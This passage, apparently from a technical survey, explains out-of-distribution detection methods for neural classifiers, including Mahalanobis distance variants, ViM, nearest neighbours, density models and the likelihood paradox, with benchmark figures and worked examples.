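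They also tried a version tuned without outliers, using adversarial examples made from normal images instead. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this worked almost as well as tuning on real outliers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 it worked much worse, and FPR@95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1% on house numbers and from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN, a collection of scenes. Lee and colleagues write that their method tuned this way still outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers. By FPR@95, it does so in 15 of their 18 combinations of network, normal data and outliers, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as the outliers.

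The choice of layers has proved hard to transfer between models and datasets. In the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often separated the outliers better than the last one. But *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that with BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet, including lower layers reduced the average AUROC from 0.87 for the last layer alone to 0.56. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that the best depth varies widely with the domain and with what counts as an outlier, and warns that weights learned on one set of outliers may be specific to that set. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left out the weighted combination of layers because it requires explicit OOD data. Most later work uses only the last layer of features.

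### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting far-OOD images but often poor at detecting near-OOD ones. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) traces this to features that don't distinguish between classes. These features add to the distance of every input, and random variation in their total can hide a real difference in other features.

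They simulated data with 1,024 features, of which only the first differed between the two classes. The outliers were centred eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean on that feature and were ordinary on the other 1,023. That offset adds 64 to the squared distance, but the other 1,023 features together add about 1,023, and this total varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 45. The AUROC was only 0.83, even though the first feature alone would have separated the outliers from the other inputs almost perfectly.

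The fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k \, (h(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_k) - (h(x) - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of this background Gaussian. A feature unrelated to the classes varies about as much within a class as it does overall, so it contributes nearly the same amount to both distances, and the subtraction removes that contribution. In the simulation, the relative distance had an AUROC of 1.

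In the example with cats and dogs, the background Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0) and covariance diag(29, 0.25). The 29 is the variance of 4 within each class plus 25 from the distance between the classes. A third image, at (0, 0), lies halfway between cats and dogs.

| Image | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 2.25 | 2.21 | 0.04 |
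| (5, 1.5) | 9 | 9.86 | −0.86 |
| (0, 0) | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |

By the plain distance, the strangest image is (5, 1.5), which has an unusual value on the second feature. By the relative distance, the strangest image is the one halfway between the classes, and (5, 1.5) is the least strange of the three, with the same score as an image at the dog mean. The second feature varies equally within classes and overall, so it doesn't affect the relative distance.

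Which ranking is better depends on where the outliers lie. If they are animals that look partly like cats and partly like dogs, they will be near (0, 0), and the relative distance is better. If they differ from normal images only on the second feature, the relative distance can't detect them. That could be an advantage if the second feature is something like the photograph's brightness, where a difference is harmless.

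On real data, the relative distance usually improved near-OOD detection, as these AUROCs from Ren and colleagues show. The DNA test used sequences from ten classes of bacteria as normal data and those from 60 other classes as outliers. The CLINC test used requests to an assistant, and the outliers were kinds of request it didn't support. ViT is an image model, and BERT is an early language model.

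| Normal data and outliers | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pre-trained only | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
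| CLINC requests | BERT, pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| CLINC requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

For the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR, the fix improved detection with Mahalanobis distance from worse than softmax confidence to slightly better. For fine-tuned models, it mostly made no difference or made detection slightly worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the normal classes had already removed most of the features that don't help distinguish those classes.

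The plain distance's performance also changed a lot during training. For the DNA classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.66 after 50,000 steps to 0.53 after 500,000, while the classifier's accuracy on test sequences rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance's performance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

Other evidence supports the warning from the worked example. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that directions in which the training features vary little contain information critical for detecting anomalies, although that information may not help with classification. Ren and colleagues found nearly the reverse for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the useful information was in the 120 directions with the most variance. They note that the earlier work was mainly about far-OOD inputs, which would explain the disagreement.

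*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both distances on 44 ImageNet networks, and its results show the same trade-off. For a ResNet-50, switching from the plain distance to the relative one lowered FPR@95 from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO, which OpenOOD v1.5 counts as near-OOD. On the other four outlier sets, most of them far-OOD, the switch raised the average FPR@95 from 44% to 64%. The pattern was the same for a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152. Averaged over all 44 networks and all five sets, FPR@95 was almost equal for the two distances, at 42.5% for the plain distance and 41.8% for the relative one.

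### ViM: adding a residual to the logits

ViM, short for "virtual-logit matching", measures how unusual an image is in the directions that the relative distance tends to discount, and takes its information about the classes from the logits. Wang and colleagues first find the main directions in which the training features vary, using 1,000 directions for a network with 2,048 features. They then split a new image's features into a part that these directions can reproduce and a remainder. The length of the remainder, called the residual $R(x)$, is small for most training images, so a large residual suggests an outlier.

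The method turns the residual into an additional logit for an imaginary "outlier" class. It multiplies $R(x)$ by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that this virtual logit is on average as large as the top real logit on training images. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha R(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)} + e^{\alpha R(x)}}$$

This gives the same ranking as $\alpha R(x) + E(x)$, the scaled residual plus the energy at $T = 1$. The photograph of a dog with logits 12, 10 and 2 has an energy of −12.13, so if its virtual logit is 12, the sum is −0.13. An outlier with identical logits would have the same score under energy alone, but if its residual is twice as large, its sum is 11.87.

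With BiT as the classifier and ImageNet as the normal data, Wang and colleagues compared the combination with its parts on four sets of outliers:

| Score | Average AUROC | FPR@95, textures | FPR@95, plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.785 | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Residual | 0.841 | 11.2% | 80.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.866 | 14.1% | 65.0% |
| ViM | 0.909 | 4.7% | 55.7% |

The residual was excellent on textures and poor on plants and animals. Detecting a new species requires fine distinctions between classes, and the residual contains no information about classes. The plant and animal images also had the smallest average residual of the four sets, 4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures. ViM did better than either of its parts on both sets, but a score based only on softmax probabilities did better still on plants and animals, with an FPR@95 of 33.3%.

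ViM's improvement over the Mahalanobis distance almost disappeared with a ViT pre-trained on a much larger collection of images. The average AUROC was 0.962 for ViM, 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.949 for energy. Wang and colleagues note that this network's training covered a much wider range of things than BiT's, so some of the outliers were probably less new to it.

### Nearest neighbours

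Both Mahalanobis distances describe each class by a single mean and a shared covariance. If the features of a class form a crescent or several separate clumps, the mean can lie in an empty region, and an outlier there would look perfectly normal. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any shape. They store the features of the training images and score a new image by its distance to the $k$-th closest one:

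$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image after the same division. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet. Using a more distant neighbour prevents a few odd training images from making an outlier look normal.

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" motivates its method with a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that each class's features are Gaussian. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with thousands of images such a test can reject the hypothesis over a departure too small to affect detection.

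Normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length, was essential. Suppose two photographs of dogs have features (10, 0) and (20, 0), and an outlier has features (8, 6). The first dog is closer to the outlier (a distance of 6.3) than to the second dog (a distance of 10). After normalisation, both dogs are at (1, 0) and the outlier is at (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.63 from them. In an ImageNet network, normalisation lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points.

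With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average FPR@95 was 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five outlier sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%). Nearest neighbours had the lower average because they were much better on the other two, both collections of scenes (18.5% against 67.7%, and 47.8% against 83.5%).

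The reported improvement on ImageNet was larger, with FPR@95 falling from 87.4% to 54.7% on a standard ResNet-50. However, the Mahalanobis baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Its average AUROC in this test was only 0.55, close to what Wang and colleagues got when they included lower layers. Energy, which requires no stored features, had an FPR@95 of 58.4% on the same network.

A fairer comparison used a network with contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. On this network, nearest neighbours reduced FPR@95 from 63.2% to 38.5%, and adding ReAct's clipping of large features reduced it to 26.5%. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, again with contrastive training, the reduction was smaller, from 45.5% to 38.8%.

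Sampling the training images reduces the burden of storing and searching a million of them. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, and $k$ reduced to 10 to match, the standard network's FPR@95 was 54.3%, about the same as with all of them.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding this distance is equivalent to estimating the best possible detector, assuming outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of normal data. Near-OOD inputs break that assumption because they gather close to the normal data or inside it.

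### Mahalanobis++: normalising the features first

How well the plain Mahalanobis distance detects outliers varies greatly between networks and doesn't track their classification accuracy. With ImageNet as the normal data and NINCO as the outliers, its FPR@95 was 31.3% for one image model, a ViT, and 58.2% for another, SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. Müller and Hein found that the cause was the length of the feature vectors, which Sun and colleagues had divided out.

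If the feature vectors of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly constant, because each squared length is a sum over many dimensions (1,024 in SwinV2-B) and the random variation in such a sum is small compared with its total. The actual lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Anomaly scores were high for images with long feature vectors and low for images with short ones, whether or not the images were outliers.

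The Mahalanobis detector could accept images with almost nothing in them. A plain black picture often produces weak responses throughout the network and therefore a short feature vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with such simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if FPR@95 was 10% or more. The Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third.

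Mahalanobis++ divides every feature list by its Euclidean length before estimating the means and the covariance, and does the same to each new image's features. All three networks then passed all 17 tests. On NINCO, SwinV2-B's FPR@95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. False alarms were also spread more evenly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the flagged normal images came from 728 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the shared covariance fitted the classes better.

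Müller and Hein compared the main scores across all 44 networks. The first column of results is an average over five outlier sets, including NINCO.

| Score | FPR@95, five sets | FPR@95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
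| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Nearest neighbours did worse here than the plain Mahalanobis distance they were meant to improve on. The results for one network in the comparison, a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, help to explain the difference. Its average FPR@95 was 95.5% with the plain Mahalanobis distance, 47.0% with nearest neighbours and 44.5% with Mahalanobis++. On that network, Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features and keeps the Gaussian, improved on the plain distance slightly more than nearest neighbours did.

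Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were ViTs whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would produce, and the third was a standard ResNet-50, where FPR@95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Normalisation also discards any information in the feature length. Sun and colleagues observed that normal images tend to have longer features than outliers, but Müller and Hein found that this isn't true of networks in general, so length isn't a reliable score either.

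Later work has tried to keep some of this information or to use more of the distances. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the lengths by an amount chosen from normal data alone, which worked better than a fixed normalisation in most settings. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on Mahalanobis++ by using the distances to all the classes, because the nearest class is often much closer than the others and the smallest distance alone does not show this.

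Outliers that resemble the training data remain hard to detect. The classes in SSB-hard, a set of outliers, resemble those of ImageNet, and Mahalanobis++ accepted 46.9%, 62.0% and 62.8% of its images with the three networks that Müller and Hein examined in most detail. With SwinV2-B, energy accepted 47.8%, fewer than Mahalanobis++. Detection is also difficult with smaller networks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on four near-OOD pairs from OpenOOD, where the plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.69. Adjusting the covariance raised the average to 0.80, but the FPR@95 was still 62.5%.

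## Density models of inputs and of features

The Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis distance are a simple density model of a network's features. A more ambitious detector learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the normal images themselves and flags any image to which the model gives a low density:

$$S(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Density modeling requires neither a classifier nor labels, and Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994 as a check on neural networks. The model estimates $p(x)$, the probability density of an input $x$, and researchers usually call $\log p(x)$ the log-likelihood. The total probability over all possible images must be one, so a model that assigns more density to some images must assign less to others. Training raises the density of normal images, so one would expect it to lower the density of unfamiliar ones.

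### The likelihood paradox

By 2018, generative models, which learn a distribution and can draw new examples from it, were good enough to try this on photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly studied Glow, a kind of model called a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into a list of equally many numbers, $z = f(x)$, through a chain of reversible steps. Training pushes these lists towards a standard Gaussian $p_Z$, and the density of an image is

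$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. If $f$ stretches a small region, that region covers more of the Gaussian and so holds more probability.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. Each model then scored test images from its own dataset and images from a very different one. Scores are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density.

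| Training data | Test images from the same source | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the outliers a higher density than normal images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the density. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with their own Glow model and got an AUROC of 0.055 on house numbers, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

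Flipping the sign of the score would not solve the problem. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, with an AUROC of 0.991. The score fails only when the two datasets are swapped, and nobody could know which case applied without seeing the outliers.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder gave the same result as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. House numbers had the higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The problem also persisted in a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, although the stretching term had at first looked responsible because it was higher for house numbers.

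### Smooth pictures get high likelihoods

Part of the answer is that house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. Suppose a model describes one pixel by a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Over a set of images with the same mean but variance $v$, the average log density is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

which rises as $v$ shrinks. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar expression for the version of Glow with equal stretching. The two datasets have similar means, but the variances of the three colour channels, summed over pixels, were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers. The expression predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's parameters are. It also predicts that making pictures greyer should raise their likelihood, and this turned out to be true. The derivation is only an approximation,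 though, and doesn't cover ordinary Glow.

Variance can't be the whole explanation. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested images of random noise and images of a single random colour. In both sets, each pixel taken alone is equally likely to have any value, so its variance is the same. Yet a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the single-colour images an average log-likelihood of −0.25 per dimension and the noise −8.22. Images of house numbers got −1.19 and CIFAR-10 test images −2.21.

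Serrà and colleagues argue that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex a picture is, which they measured by the size of its losslessly compressed file. The correlation between file size and log-likelihood was −0.9 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone detected house numbers about as badly as Glow did, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083. The two differed more on photographs of faces, where file size got 0.414 and Glow 0.621.

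Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside flows to find out why simplicity matters so much. Many layers of a flow split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern and use one half, $x_a$, to transform the other half, $x_b$:

$$y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) \cdot e^{s(x_a)}$$

Here $t$ and $s$ are outputs of a small neural network. A large $s$ raises the stretching term, but it also makes $y_b$ large, and so unlikely under the Gaussian, unless $t$ nearly cancels $x_b$. The likelihood is therefore high when the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the layer can multiply the error by 10 before it reaches 1, which adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats to the stretching term for that pixel (a nat is a unit like the bit, but with natural logarithms). An error of 0.01 allows a factor of 100, which adds 4.6 nats.

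Neighbouring pixels are alike in almost any picture, so a flow trained only on clothing could also fill in the missing pixels of a handwritten digit. House numbers have large patches of one colour, which makes their missing pixels even easier to fill in. When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the network so that it could not simply copy neighbouring pixels, the flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

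The flows could separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of faces, and it separated the two clearly. But it gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one kind of outlier did not help it detect another.

### Typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a different explanation a year later. In many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be one that the distribution almost never produces. Take a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, where

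$$\log p(x) = -\frac{4096}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2}$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions is highest at the origin. The squared length $\lVert x \rVert^2$ of a random sample is a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 4,096, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \cdot 4096} \approx 90$. A typical sample thus has a log density about 2,048 nats below that of the origin, give or take 45. Almost all samples still lie in a thin shell about 64 units from the origin, which researchers call the typical set, because the region near the origin has so little volume.

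Something similar happens with images. The model trained on clothing gave a completely black picture the highest density of any input tested, but researchers never saw it generate one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their score is

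$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out normal images.

The test detected several of the datasets that had caused the paradox, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied greatly between generative models. Using batches also makes the task easier, because the average likelihood of many images varies less than the likelihood of a single image. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely OOD.

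Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images, using the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 with the plain likelihood to 0.845. On CIFAR-100 it barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.576, and on faces it fell from 0.621 to 0.458. A test of this kind can't detect outliers whose likelihoods are close to the average for normal images.

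### Is the density wrong, or the idea of using it?

If typicality is the explanation, the model may have learned the distribution well and the mistake lies in the test. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between the typical set and the region of highest density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density is little help in identifying strange inputs, because density depends on the coordinates used to represent them.

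Consider a factory that cuts squares with sides uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 cm. Measured by side length $s$, every square has the same density, 0.5. Measured by area, the density is $0.5/(2s) = 1/(4s)$, which is 2.5 for a square with a side of 0.1 cm and about 0.16 for one with a side of 1.6 cm. The squares haven't changed, but by area the small one looks 16 times more normal. The general rule for a reversible change of coordinates $f$ is

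$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = p_{\text{old}}(x) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of data points by density. Some coordinates even make the density uniform, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. Pixel values are only one possible choice of coordinates, and nobody chose them to make density match what people consider unusual.

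Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models instead. They argue that no one would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, however many were collected. The true density of CIFAR-10 there should then be zero, and a perfect model would detect every house number. Changing coordinates multiplies the density by a finite factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, and that intuitions about which high-dimensional distributions overlap deserve some scepticism.

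For house numbers, estimation error seems the more likely cause, and the error could be tiny. Glow trained on house numbers gives them 2.057 bits per dimension. Suppose a model mixes this density, at a weight of one in a million, with a perfect model of CIFAR-10. The small weight adds about 20 bits per image, so house numbers get roughly 2.06 bits per dimension, still far below the 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images under Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The mixture would fit CIFAR-10 almost as well as the perfect model, and only one in a million of its samples would be a house number. Estimation error would then explain why a model gives house numbers a high density, and typicality would explain how it can do so and still almost never generate them.

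The training objective does little to prevent such errors because it only uses the density at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that there is always another density that has the same value as the model's at every training image and is arbitrarily high on any chosen finite set of outliers. Which density a model learns depends on its architecture. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) makes the related point that many density models fit the same data and a single one is unreliable away from that data.

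A model that is too simple for its data can fail more obviously, by assigning its highest density where there are no data. If half the training values are near −1 and half near 1, the best single Gaussian peaks at 0. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a toy case like this to argue that the paradox should not have been surprising.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove a limit that applies to every detector in this report. A detector reduces each input to one number, and two different distributions of inputs can produce the same distribution of that number. Suppose the normal source is a fair die and the detector scores each roll by its probability under that die. A die that always lands on four gets a score of 1/6 on every roll, just as the fair die does, so the detector can do no better than chance. Every score fails to separate some outlier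 distributions from the normal one in this way, so a detector can only do well under some assumption about what the outliers will be like.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio states such an assumption openly, by comparing the model of normal data with a second model $p_0$ that stands for everything else:

$$S(x) = -\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

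*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains $p_0$ on randomly altered copies of the normal images. The alterations destroy the objects but preserve many background statistics, such as the number of black pixels. If an image's density is roughly a background part times an object part, and both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels and the ratio depends on the object. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features.

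In figures that Serrà and colleagues collected, this ratio had an AUROC of 0.997 for digits against clothing and 0.912 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. The method also helped on genome sequences. Its weakness is that someone has to choose how to alter the data and how strongly.

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor instead of training a second model. An ideal code for a distribution $p_0$ uses $-\log_2 p_0(x)$ bits to encode $x$, so a compressed file of $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a density of $2^{-L(x)}$. Their score is the number of bits the image takes under the trained model minus the number it takes under the compressor. A plain picture that takes 1.2 bits per dimension under the model and 0.8 under the compressor scores 0.4. A busy photograph that takes 2.2 and 3.0 scores −0.8, so it looks more normal than the plain picture despite its lower likelihood under the model.

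The table gives their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and FLIF as the compressor.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
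| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the paradox but helps much less with near-OOD images. Even Glow's AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is inflated, because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the normal set. New CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618 against that set, even though they are in-distribution. The score has no parameters to tune, but it depends on the choice of compressor. For distinguishing digits from clothing, Glow's AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

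Training on outliers did not make density models competitive on near-OOD images either. In the same comparison, the outlier-training method from Hendrycks and colleagues scored 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a classifier but 0.685 with a generative model.

Other recent detectors use a generative model without relying on its likelihood alone. Lu and colleagues describe one that also estimates the local dimension of the model's distribution around an image, which helps identify regions of high density but negligible total probability. Others corrupt an image, have a diffusion model reconstruct it, and flag the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

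### Densities fitted to features

If fitting a density model to pixels biases it towards texture and smoothness, fitting it to features that describe the objects might work better. Kirichenko and colleagues ran three image sets through an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted flows to the resulting 1,792 features instead of the pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC rose from 0.560 to 0.9999 on faces and from 0.060 to 0.733 on house numbers. The reduction in dimension can't explain much of this improvement, since there are more than half as many features as pixel values (1,792 versus 3,072).

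The 0.733 is still modest for a far-OOD set. Lee and colleagues got 0.939 on the same pair from a plain Mahalanobis distance on the last features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that good features matter more than a flexible density model. The EfficientNet behind the 0.733 was also trained on a huge labelled collection, so that detector did not rely on normal data alone.

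Feature densities can also predict ordinary classification mistakes. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the density was low. They used low density to detect misclassified test images, adversarial examples and OOD inputs.

A density model of features can't detect an outlier if the network gives it the same features as a normal image. This problem is called feature collapse, and van Amersfoort and colleagues discussed it in 2020. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, with dogs near (1, 0) and cats near (−1, 0). A classifier needs only the first number to tell dogs from cats, so it may learn the single feature $h(x) = x_1$. An outlier at (1, 5) then has the same feature value as a dog at (1, 0).

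One remedy is to train the network so that it roughly preserves distances:

$$a \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le b \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound $a$ keeps different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper bound $b$ keeps small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. Residual networks are convenient for this because each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

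$$(1 - c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x')) \rVert \le (1 + c)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by scaling down the weights of each layer. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, combines this kind of training with a Gaussian for each class and flags inputs whose features have a low total density:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h(x); \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

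This method gives every class its own covariance $\Sigma_k$, unlike the standard Mahalanobis detector. It needs only one network, so it takes much less compute than an ensemble.

The protection against collapse is weaker than the formulas suggest. With $c = 0.5$, one block keeps at least half the distance between two inputs, but ten blocks guarantee only about a thousandth of it. The lower bound can't hold for a whole image classifier such as ResNet-50, which turns the 150,528 pixel values of a standard ImageNet input into 2,048 features. Any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features.

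Preserving distances is also least useful for near-OOD images. If a photograph of a new breed is close in pixels to one of a known breed, the lower bound allows their features to be close too. Two photographs of the same dog in different light can be further apart in pixels than photographs of a dog and a wolf in the same pose. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly could therefore still score the wolf as more normal than the same dog in different light.

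## What shared benchmarks measured

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed a detector and also chose the network, outliers and rival methods to test it with. Zhang and colleagues compared the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of normal data and outliers, so scores from different papers often can't be compared. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, covers 40 methods under common rules.

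### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

The benchmark's four sets of normal images are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For each CIFAR set, the near-OOD outliers are the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. The far-OOD sets for ImageNet are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

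Methods that work on an already trained classifier all use the same one for each dataset. For CIFAR, this is a ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained three times from different random starts so they could average the results. For ImageNet, it is a public ResNet-50 that classifies 76.2% of test images correctly.

Many detectors also have settings to choose, such as the limit at which ReAct clips features. OpenOOD v1.5 tries the possible settings on a separate validation set and keeps the one with the best AUROC. For ImageNet, the validation set has 5,000 normal images and 1,763 outliers from OpenImage-O. For CIFAR, it has 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The validation outliers don't share any classes with the test outliers.

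This is much stricter than tuning on the test outliers, but it still gives detectors some help because the validation outliers come from the same collection as one of the test sets. An engineer who doesn't know what outliers to expect has no comparable data.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

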